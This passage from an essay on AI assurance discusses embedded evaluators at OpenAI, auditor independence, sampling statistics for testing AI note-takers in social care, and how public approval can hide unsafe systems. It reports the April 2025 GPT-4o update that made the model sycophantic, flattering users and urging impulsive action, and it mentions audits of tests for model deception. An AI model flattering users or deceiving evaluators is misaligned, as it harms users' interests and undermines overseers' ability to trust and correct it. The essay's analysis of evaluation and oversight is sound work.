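- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, it sets its own priorities.
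- Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the full report.

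The strictest term bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce will have access to at least one. This removes much of the public benefit of working on site. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that testing only the finished version misses them. The public won't see what Transluce finds about these risks, though the board committee will.

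Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI differ again. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI's staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the organisation's right to explain its limits in public as an essential part of the deal.

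Apollo used that right early. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that Apollo thought the access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, and that its head of research called the scope "one part of one model's training". Mowshowitz had already argued that OpenAI's terms fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He still welcomed the pilots as valuable work that OpenAI had allowed voluntarily. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

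### What access allows an auditor to conclude

A clean audit report is good evidence only if the auditor would probably have found a serious fault. Suppose that 30 of every 100 companies have a serious gap between their written safety rules and what staff do. An auditor who sees only the documents and the finished product detects the gap one time in five, so 24 of the 30 get a clean report, as do the 70 companies without a gap. About a quarter of the clean reports (24 of 94) are wrong. If an auditor who can read internal logs and question staff detects the gap four times in five, only 6 of 76 clean reports are wrong, or about 8%. Both auditors might write "we found no serious problems", but the reader should trust the second auditor's report much more.

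Redaction causes a different problem, because METR has seen the evidence and drawn its conclusion but the reader has to trust its judgement. When OpenAI limits what Apollo Research can examine, Apollo may be unable to reach a conclusion, however open the final report is. If a company will grant either wide access or an open report but not both, wide access with heavy redaction is usually better, provided the evaluator can describe what the company removed.

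Readers of an audit or certificate rely on the evaluator's independence, but in ordinary certification the company under examination pays. The supplier pays its ISO certifier and its notified body, and the employer or software vendor pays for a New York bias audit. Local Law 144 bars auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but it doesn't count the audit fee as such an interest. An auditor known to be strict may still lose clients to a more lenient one.

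Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for its assessment, and Transluce is also unpaid for its pilot. But both used computing supplied by the company they assessed, and they need its permission to assess it again. Transluce hopes for a larger assessment in early 2027, which OpenAI could refuse. This dependence gives them a reason to please the company, though a weaker one than a fee would. Goodfire's independence is more open to question because it had reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work than assessment.

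Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. Paying auditors from a common fund would probably do most to remove their incentive to please the companies they audit, but someone would have to collect the money and assign auditors to companies.

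### Matching the scheme to the system

Some of these schemes come close to asking whether the public accepts a system. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to work out what interested parties need and expect, but the company can do this without consulting them. The AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, to describe which groups a system may affect and how it could harm them, but not to ask those groups whether they accept it. In New York, the notice to candidates must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. Kim and colleagues count affected communities among the stakeholders, but their interview guide is for checking whether each stakeholder carried out their responsibilities.

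A buyer of the hiring tool or the note-taker will usually need more than one scheme, and the error rates have to come from testing in the place of use, which the next section covers. The European entries in the table apply only to systems sold or used in the EU, so an English council would have to write equivalent requirements into its contract.

| System | Scheme | Question it answers | Question of acceptance that no scheme asks |
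|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | Local Law 144 bias audit | Does the tool select people of different sexes and races at similar rates? | Would applicants accept software ranking them, and would they want the choice of a human instead? |
| Hiring tool | EU conformity assessment, compulsory from December 2027 | Does the provider declare that the tool meets the Act's requirements? | As above |
| Public-sector summariser, such as a social care note-taker | Third-party assurance on the model of Kim and colleagues | Did the people who built, bought and use it follow good practice, and what should they improve? | Do the people in the meeting accept the recording, and on what conditions? |
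| Public-sector summariser | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the supplier | Does the supplier have a working system for managing its AI risks? | As above |
| General-purpose model | Frontier audit at a stated assurance level | Are the developer's safety claims true, as far as the auditor could see? | Do people accept this company deciding what the model may do, and how far it should spread? |

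## Testing a system in the setting where it is used

A council that buys a certified AI note-taker still doesn't know how often the tool makes mistakes in its own meetings. To find out, somebody has to compare a sample of the notes with recordings of what people said. An auditor first replaces a vague claim, such as "the summaries are accurate", with one that can be tested, such as "fewer than 2% of the notes that social workers file contain a serious error". The auditor then has to decide what counts as an error, which notes to check and how many errors are too many, and should write these decisions down before seeing any results.

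### What counts as an error

Researchers who study AI-written medical notes often sort errors into four types. For a social care assessment, they might look like this:

- omission: the summary leaves out that a woman fell twice last month;
- addition: it mentions a carer whom nobody talked about;
- wrong output: it has her daughter visiting daily, when she said weekly;
- irrelevant or misplaced text: it records the falls under "hobbies", where no one will look for them.

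These errors differ in how much harm they can do, so the auditor also needs a scale of severity. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes one that doctors at the University of California, Davis used during a two-month pilot in 2024. The doctors rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. An irrelevant note about a patient's ability to use a computer scored 1, confusing two kinds of heart test scored 2, and wrongly stating that a patient had diabetes scored 4.

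The doctors rated 356 AI drafts. They found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and content from the visit that the tool got wrong or should have left out in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), at least one error scored 4 or 5. Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The 5.3% estimate may also be too low, because the doctors had volunteered for the pilot and judged notes of their own visits, usually a few hours later. They could easily have forgotten the same details that the tool left out.

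Error rates also depend heavily on how strict the reviewer is. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 medical consultations, most of them with actors as patients, through three commercial note-taking products, which produced 565 notes. One AI model looked for possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations.

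Fox and colleagues then had one model judge 1,295 of the possible errors under two different instructions. When told to reject any error it could defensibly reject, the model confirmed 9.3% of them. When told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it confirmed 79.0%. The share of the same notes with a confirmed error was 28% under the panel's strict standard and 97% under the lenient one. If one supplier reports an error rate of 5% and another reports 30%, the second may still have the better product, with a reviewer that counts more things as errors.

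Fox and colleagues work for Composo, a company that runs its own evaluation tool, but they published their instructions and the evidence for every error. They had two clinicians check samples without knowing which errors the panel had confirmed. A physician who co-wrote the study agreed with 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. Between them they also saw 13 rejected errors and thought all of them were genuine. The 31.3% is therefore probably an undercount by the standards of a working clinician.

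A council could avoid much of this trouble by giving its reviewers one written question, such as "Could this error change what care the person gets?" Two reviewers should mark some of the same notes separately, to check whether they understand the question the same way.

### How many notes to check

The auditor should pick notes at random from all the meetings in a period, including those with a television on in the background, because social workers may leave out the awkward ones if they choose. For each note, the auditor needs the recording, the AI draft and the version the social worker filed, and has to collect the recording, with the consent of the people recorded, before the council deletes it.

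Suppose the auditor checks 300 filed notes and finds no serious errors. The true rate could still be about 1%. If a proportion p of all notes contain a serious error, the chance that a random sample of n notes contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the highest p at which a clean sample would still turn up 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n.

If 300 test notes contain no serious errors, the statistical "rule of three" puts the upper limit on the true error rate at about 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. A council that files 100,000 notes a year could therefore still have up to 1,000 serious errors a year. It could also have none, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

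The rule also gives the number of notes needed for a given pass mark. To show that the rate is below 2%, the council could check 150 notes and require that none contains a serious error. But good tools would often fail this test. A tool with a true rate of 1%, half the permitted level, has a 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%, chance of making no serious errors in 150 notes, so it would fail nearly four times out of five. With a larger sample, the council could allow a few errors and bad tools would still be likely to fail.

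| Notes checked | Serious errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 5% | 22% |
| 600 | 6 | 4% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 4% | 79% |

The council has to choose a row before the test. Otherwise, an auditor who finds 14 errors in 1,000 notes will be tempted to pass the tool because 1.4% is less than 2%. A tool with a true error rate of 2% would make 14 or fewer errors in about one test in ten.

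### Testing for particular groups

A tool can pass overall and still work badly for some people. If the 300 clean notes include only 30 from speakers with a particular accent, the rule of three gives 3/30, so up to about 10% of that group's notes could contain a serious error. To lower that bound to 1% for every group, the auditor needs 300 recordings from each. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) lists several conditions worth testing, including accents, slang, illness, background noise and people talking over one another, but few councils could afford 300 recordings for each.

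A cheaper approach is to change one characteristic, keep everything else the same and compare the results. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) did this at the London School of Economics with social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people from a London council. Meta's Llama 3 corrected the spelling and then rewrote each description with the person's gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". Rickman discarded any pair whose two versions had different numbers of sentences or, ignoring gendered words, different numbers of words per sentence.

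Four models then summarised both versions of every description at six lengths, which made 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries. Two dated from 2019 (Meta's BART and Google's T5) and two from 2024 (Llama 3 itself and Google's Gemma). Since the originals differed only in gender, any consistent difference between the men's and women's summaries came from the model.

Rickman found no significant gender differences for Llama 3, a few for the older models, and the largest for Gemma. In one case, BART described a woman as making "unwise decisions" about her care but omitted this for a man whose case was otherwise identical.

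| Uses in Gemma's summaries | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Words about physical health | 15,065 | 14,391 |
| Words about mental health | 3,623 | 3,351 |
| "unable" | 373 | 276 |
| "complex" | 167 | 105 |
| "disabled" | 18 | 1 |
| "text" | 2,726 | 5,042 |

The last row is high for women because Gemma often began women's summaries by describing the document ("The text describes...") when it would have described a man directly. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications". The differences in reported conditions arose mostly because Gemma left out women's conditions. It rarely invented conditions for men, since Rickman found only 18 invented medical terms in the summaries from all four models.

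Words about physical health were only about 5% more common for men, but the effect on one person could be large if the missing detail was the reason she needed help. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) warns that women could receive less care as a result, because councils allocate care by perceived need. This is plausible, but Rickman didn't test whether social workers who read the summaries would make different decisions.

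Rickman tested the models on a research computer, using short notes that people had already written. A product such as Magic Notes starts from a recording, and LSE said it was unclear which models councils were using. The audit therefore doesn't show that any council's note-taker is biased, or that a product using Llama 3 would be fair.

A council could still use the method by having actors perform the same assessment twice, once with a male client and once with a female one, or in two accents, and running both recordings through its own product. This test would miss some important cases, though. Rickman had to remove records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because swapping the gender would have changed the situation. The council would have to check notes on these subjects against real recordings.

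Meetings with an interpreter also need their own test. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports a test of two products on staged medical encounters that included 20 interpreting errors. One product repeated 11 of the errors in its note and the other repeated 12. Of the 10 errors that misreported the patient's words, one product repeated 8 and the other repeated all 10. Twenty errors give only a rough estimate, but a social worker who doesn't speak the client's language has little chance of catching such a mistake when checking the note.

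### Measuring the human check

Suppliers usually answer worries about errors by saying that a person checks every draft. In the earlier council example, a careful check caught four serious errors out of five. If the check catches only half, the 5% error rate in the drafts becomes 2.5% in the filed notes, and the council misses its 2% target. The council needs a catch rate of at least 60%, so it has to find out the actual rate.

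*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often revised details such as names, doses and test results. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a trial in which one of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the mistake, but the least experienced left it in.

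Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong, so the reviewer has to remember what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to Fox and colleagues' study, collects the published evidence. In one study, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words, which are easier to spot than missing facts. A social worker who checks a summary from memory at the end of the day will probably do worse than the clinicians with the source document.

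Counting edits doesn't measure the share of errors that a reviewer catches. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that a reviewer may make few edits because the draft is good or because the review is careless. Taylor and colleagues report that doctors left 14.9% of drafts unchanged, and that the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another.

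A better method is to plant errors. The council could tell staff that some drafts over the next few months will contain deliberate mistakes, without saying which, and have someone remove any that staff miss before the note goes on file. If social workers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%, give or take 11 points, which is well above 60%. The planted errors should include omissions, and the test should run in the busiest teams on ordinary working days. Staff who know about the test will probably look harder than usual, so even this result is likely to be slightly too high.

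The council could add a second AI to check the first, but this is not yet a good substitute. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also tested AI checkers on notes from the three commercial products. The most sensitive checker flagged 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44% of the notes in which Fox and colleagues had found no errors. Staff who got that many false alarms might soon ignore them.

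### Weak evidence from suppliers

Most buyers see a supplier's figures before they have their own. If the supplier gives only an average score, the buyer should ask how many notes contained a serious error. The doctors at Davis scored each draft out of 4 for overall quality, and the median was 4.0, even though one draft in nineteen contained a potentially dangerous error. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the notes from six products as "good" or "excellent", but all six had left something out.

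A buyer should also ask who chose the test cases. In Fox and colleagues' study, 43.4% of notes from recorded British consultations had an error, compared with 13.5% of notes from one set of scenarios that an author had written. A supplier free to choose between the two could cut its reported error rate by more than two-thirds without improving the product.

Satisfaction ratings are easy to collect, and suppliers sometimes present them as evidence of accuracy, which they don't measure. The 93% of social workers who wanted to keep Magic Notes may have missed errors in their notes. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a medical group that judged safety from clinicians' checks of their own notes and reported no change in patient satisfaction. Patients can say whether the doctor listened to them, but that doesn't show whether the note was accurate.

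An error rate also means little without a comparison, because people make mistakes in their notes too. In the emergency department trial, the researchers found six omissions in the AI drafts and looked for the same items in notes that doctors had written by hand. The doctors had left them out of 21 of 36 notes. However, UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports a study in which AI notes were consistently worse than clinicians' notes. A tool that makes serious errors in 2% of notes would halve the error rate at a council where 4% of typed notes contain them, but quadruple it at a council where 0.5% do.

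A fair comparison requires the same reviewers to judge both kinds of note under the same instructions, without knowing which is which. A council should do this before it introduces the tool, because few typed notes will be left to compare once everyone has switched.

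## When approval hides an unsafe system

Most councils will have an approval figure for an AI note-taker long before they have an error rate, because asking people takes less work than comparing notes with recordings. When someone asks about errors, the council may be tempted to answer with the approval figure. This is called laundering, or using approval on one question to cover for failure on another. It can happen without anyone lying, since a manager may sincerely believe that a tool most people like must be reasonably safe.

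Approval would be good evidence of safety if unsafe tools seldom won it. Suppose a council thinks a tool has an 80% chance of being safe. Suppose also that residents, who can't see the errors, would approve of 80% of safe tools and 70% of unsafe ones. Once they approve of this one, the chance that it is safe is

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.82,

which is barely higher than before. If residents knew enough to reject four unsafe tools out of five, the same approval would raise the chance to 94%.

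Approval can win out over safety in at least four ways:

- people approve on the basis of facts that are untrue in practice;
- users like the very property that makes the system harmful;
- whoever asks the question picks the people who answer it;
- people read a certificate for one thing as proof of another.

### A check that may not happen

Public support for AI notes in social care depends on a person checking them. Carers in the experiment by Meers and colleagues turned against the AI summary when nobody checked it, and most members of Nesta's panels chose human oversight as one of their most important safeguards. Neither group could know how social workers check notes in practice.

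The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed people at 17 councils about AI transcription tools in social care and reported its findings in February 2026. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice service on care law, the research covered England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025. Oliver Bruff, a researcher on the project, presented the findings in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. Most of the 39 interviews were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with council managers and experts from industry and universities.

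The social workers accepted that they were responsible for what the software wrote, but had very different ideas of what checking it meant. Some went through each draft line by line and saved no time. Others took about two minutes to look for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article by the institute's associate director, adds that some people spent hours checking and that it is unclear how much is enough.

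Some of the errors were serious. One draft reported that a client had thoughts of suicide, which the client had never mentioned. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that the social worker caught the error and told the researchers it "could have had implications further on down the road". Another interviewee had seen notes on a child's file with the wrong names or remarks about somebody's cat, because a colleague had not proofread them. Bruff also described drafts that recorded the weather or the family's pets when the important fact was that a child's parents were having intense arguments.

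None of the social workers said that errors had slipped through their own checks, but some had noticed errors in colleagues' notes. Those colleagues were presumably just as confident in their own checking, so a social worker's assurance that they check carefully is weak evidence that they catch the mistakes. In *Scribe and Prejudice*, Rowley quotes the report's finding that some social workers were less aware of the risks than others, which made oversight inconsistent.

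The study does not show that any particular product is unsafe. The interviewees used several tools, and Bruff named Magic Notes, Microsoft Copilot and products from established social care software suppliers as examples of what is on the market. The study also gives no error rate. Bruff said it was hard to tell how often errors occur because each council does its own evaluation and most focus on time saved. Thirty-nine interviews can establish that a kind of error happens and that checking varies, but not how common either is.

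Parker also points out that the tools, used responsibly, may produce notes as good as or better than those of a stretched social worker. This is plausible, since some interviewees thought the software recorded things they would have forgotten. Four social workers in South Korea who tried an AI note-taker for two weeks said the same in Joung, Nam and colleagues' *Making Visible, Making Invisible*. But these are social workers' impressions, and Parker says councils have no detailed information on how the tools compare for accuracy or bias. Even if the notes are as good, an approval figure that assumed a careful check doesn't show support for using the tools without one.

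Some councils take the check seriously. In the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, who directs social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council, said that staff there have to edit every note from Magic Notes and that managers add another layer of quality control. Morgan did not describe measuring how many errors these checks catch. Morgan also said that families are encouraged by the tool and trust the record to be accurate "because they see that it's there". But a detailed record can be wrong, and few families will compare it with what they said. Morgan likened the tool to a Dictaphone with a typist. That description would win approval easily, but a typist would not normally add a suicide risk, and the software also draws up lists of actions from meetings.

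A tool's success can also weaken the checks on its output. One manager in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study wanted to find out whether the time saved would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. Parker argues that councils should protect some of that time for reviewing drafts. If they don't, the second visit will leave no time for the check that residents approved.

### When users like the harmful part

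OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a different case, because the people who approved of it were using the real product and nobody had misdescribed it to them. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made it sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with people and flattered them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

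Before the release, OpenAI ran standard tests of the model's abilities and chat behaviour, and the results were generally good. It also ran A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", though they were mostly worried about its tone and style. None of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and the safety tests concentrated on malicious users. OpenAI gave the users' ratings more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update.

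OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial alone. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, this probably weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

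If that is right, the A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault. Training had rewarded answers that users rated well, and the test then measured user ratings again. Testing on ten times as many people would have given a more precise estimate of how much they liked the model, but no more information about whether it was good for them. Such approval can even be evidence against a system's safety. If users in the earlier example approved of 90% of unsafe tools and 80% of safe ones, their approval would lower the chance that the tool is safe from 80% to 78%.

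OpenAI's account doesn't include the ratings, the number of testers or any measure of harm, and it comes from the company that made the mistake. It is still useful evidence, because a company gains little by admitting that it overruled its own experts. The account also gives a reason to listen to users. Someone who gives one answer a thumbs-up may still complain after two days' use, and user feedback over the weekend was one of the signals that exposed the problem.

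In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This helps only if people eventually notice the harm. Someone may remain grateful for years to a chatbot that encouraged them to break with their family. OpenAI later made a commitment that seems better, to treat problems such as deception and bad personality as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good.

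Warning users that a chatbot is sycophantic may not be enough to stop them from liking it and being swayed by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked with a sycophantic chatbot for eight turns about a real dilemma from their own relationships. They saw no label, a label saying that the chatbot was an AI, or a warning that it was sycophantic, with or without an explanation of the effects. The sycophancy warnings lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 of a standard deviation. This is a small effect, as the average person who saw a warning would still trust the chatbot more than about 43% of those who saw no label. The warnings did not make people feel any less understood, and had little effect on how far the advice influenced them.

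Note-taking software may have a milder version of this problem. The less time social workers spend checking drafts, the more time the tool saves them and the better they will probably rate it. High satisfaction in a busy team could therefore partly reflect careless checking.

### Picking who answers

An assessor can also get a flattering result by choosing a convenient audience, as the golf course's promoters did when they balloted mostly the areas that favoured the course. This can happen unintentionally too. Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 staff to use Magic Notes but left its use optional, and by February 2026 it had about 300 regular users. A survey of regular users would miss the other 800 or so trained staff. If, hypothetically, 90% of regular users and 30% of the others liked the tool, the survey would show 90% approval, while approval among everyone trained would be 46%.

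The same thing can happen with the people whose meetings the software records. Some social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study said they would not use the software with people who have paranoia or schizophrenia, because it would distress them. Others were uneasy about recording children who had bad memories of police interviews. Not recording these people is good care, but a council that then surveys only the people it recorded will leave out many of those most likely to object. The better its social workers judge whom not to record, the more the survey will overstate approval. Next to the approval rate, the council should report how many meetings went unrecorded because staff decided against it or the person refused.

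### Seals and trust

People who can't inspect a system may rely on a seal of approval from someone who has. Researchers can test how people respond to a seal by putting it on a made-up system, so the system's actual quality can't affect the response. Such tests have had mixed results.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with descriptions of AI systems, some of which carried a "trustworthy AI" certification label. A simple label raised people's trust in the AI and their intention to use it, and a label that listed the principles of trustworthy AI raised both further. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled ones less. A careful developer without a label could therefore lose customers to a careless one with a label. The first experiment had 128 participants, mostly in Germany, whom the researchers recruited through social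 media and direct messages, so its exact figures may not apply to the wider public.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found almost no effect. They asked 520 people online to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it to let an adviser invest. One group had an AI adviser with no information about its quality; another had an AI adviser certified by TÜV, the German body known for testing cars; a third had an AI adviser with a mathematical proof of correct behaviour; and a fourth had a certified human.

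| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average amount invested | Belief that they understood the adviser (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | 2.95 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | 3.16 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | 3.30 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | 3.25 |

Trust and investment did not differ significantly between the three AI advisers. The certified adviser's description warned that certification did not ensure that it worked correctly, which may be why the label had so little effect. Suppliers are unlikely to include such a warning in their brochures. But people with the verified adviser believed significantly more strongly that they understood how it worked, although its description contained very little about this. A seal could therefore make people less inclined to ask questions without increasing their trust, which would be bad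 for oversight.

In medicine, official approval matters to patients. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 3,000 American adults, who were more likely to trust and choose an AI tool if it had Food and Drug Administration approval or a national or local certificate. They also responded to better performance, so they did not treat approval as a substitute for it. In the survey experiment in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, regulatory approval multiplied the odds that people would use an AI device by 1.73, and high performance multiplied them by 1.59. Approval also multiplied the odds of wanting a second opinion by 0.63, so if half of patients would otherwise have wanted one, about 39% would still want one after hearing of the approval. Forgoing a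 second opinion because of approval is dangerous unless the regulator tested for the faults that a second doctor would catch.

A seal seems to matter most before people have experience of the system. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Certification made them more trusting and less vigilant at first, but the effect shrank once they had used the system. Participants in Tausch and colleagues' study also cared much more about whether the investment had made money than about the adviser's credentials. Users of a chatbot or an investment app can correct a mistaken first impression by using it. A job applicant or someone whose care needs are being assessed seldom finds out what the software got wrong, so a misleading seal may keep its effect on them.

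Older research on shopping websites suggests how the misreading works. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which shoppers took a seal covering a site's business and security practices as a sign that its products were good. They also cite a 2020 study in which seals raised trust only in websites that had not already earned much of it, so the companies with the most to gain from a seal may be those that people are right to doubt. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023), an early study of AI labels, reported that labels could ease worries about privacy but that worries about a model's performance were harder to address, which is sensible because a privacy certificate doesn't measure performance.

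Saying that a system has been audited can itself win trust. Page Center's *Communicating with job candidates about the ethical use of AI* describes three studies of job advertisements from an invented employer. One sample advertisement said that a third party audited the company's use of AI "to ensure ethical hiring practices". People trusted the employer more when its advertisement included statements like this than when it mentioned AI without them. The advertisements also gave other information, so the audit statement may not explain the whole difference. But the sample was based on New York's rules, which require a bias audit that no tool can fail, so an employer could truthfully print the statement even after a very bad result.

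### Audit washing

Critics call this audit washing. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), drawing on a 2024 review by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, describes it as powerful interests using audits to appear accountable without being so. The review also found that AI audits outside universities often lead to significant sanctions and changes. For example, Britain's Information Commissioner fined TikTok in 2023 for misusing children's data. Whether an audit has consequences depends heavily on what its standard requires.

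*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines ASB 018, an American standard from 2020 for auditing software that analyses DNA in criminal cases. The software compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's and produces a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits one account of whose DNA is in the sample than another. Before using the software on real cases, a laboratory has to test it and work out which kinds of sample it handles acceptably. ASB 018 sets out how to do this.

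Jin and colleagues read five published audit reports and concluded that all could count as compliant, but none fulfilled the standard's purpose. The audits mainly tested the software on its own, although its results depend heavily on the analyst's choices, such as the estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample. The reports avoided calling errors failures and did not use them to limit when laboratories could use the software. They also left out details that an outsider would need to verify their claims. The standard's vague wording permitted all this. Laboratories had to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they could do with little or no testing.

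The missing limits matter in court. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the DNA sample fell outside the range that the laboratory's own tests had covered. An audit that sets no range gives judges no such reason to exclude results. In another case, the court counted the software's compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the evidence. A weak audit can therefore help the side presenting the evidence more than a thorough one would. Jin and colleagues studied only five reports and did not show that the software had got any case wrong. But the developers of one such program say that laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 cases, so even a rare failure could affect many people.

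An accurate audit can still give false reassurance if it averages results over the wrong group. HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* reports on a Stanford study of four million job applications, which found that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit overall while screening out Black and Asian candidates for particular roles. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen.

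| Role | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 200 of 500 | 220 of 500 | 1.10 |
| Analyst | 100 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 300 of 1,000 | 270 of 1,000 | 0.90 |

An employer could truthfully publish the impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the usual warning level of 0.8, even though Black applicants for the analyst job are half as likely to get through. The audit covered the tool's overall record, but applicants would take it as a finding about the job they were applying for.

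Deliberate concealment is harder to guard against. Brundage and colleagues note that financial audits have a poor record of detecting fraud, and that collapses such as Enron and Wirecard showed how much auditors' independence matters. They recommend that an audit regime for frontier AI either explicitly exclude some kinds of deception or pay for much deeper access. The first option costs little and would do a lot to prevent audit washing, provided the company discloses the exclusion wherever it advertises the audit.

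### Whether deliberation exposes risks

Supporters of public deliberation can fairly reply that it exposes risks. Nesta's panels doubted the human check months before the Ada Lovelace Institute's study appeared, and they and the NHS panel both asked for spot checks. Anyone who read the full reports would have learned about the weakness in the human check.

This is a good defence of the discussions, but a weaker defence of the panels' percentages. The panels rated a tool whose notes a social worker would check, and their request for spot checks shows that they doubted this would always happen. The report's text includes that doubt, but the headline figure is still based on the assumption that the notes are checked. Organisers could fix this by asking for two ratings, one with spot checks by managers and one without. A council without spot checks would then have to quote the second rating.

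Deliberation works better against some kinds of laundering than others. A group with good information and an independent briefing can question a false description or notice that the people most affected are missing. It is less likely to catch a harm that feels pleasant, as the experiment with sycophancy warnings suggests, or an error that nobody has measured. A panel's requests also don't bind councils, and Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that current approaches to ethics and evaluation are "limited and light-touch". If councils don't test whether checking works, the panel's request only makes the report look more reassuring.

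### Checks on an approval claim

A resident, journalist or councillor who comes across a claim that people approve of an AI system can ask the following questions, most of which need no technical knowledge.

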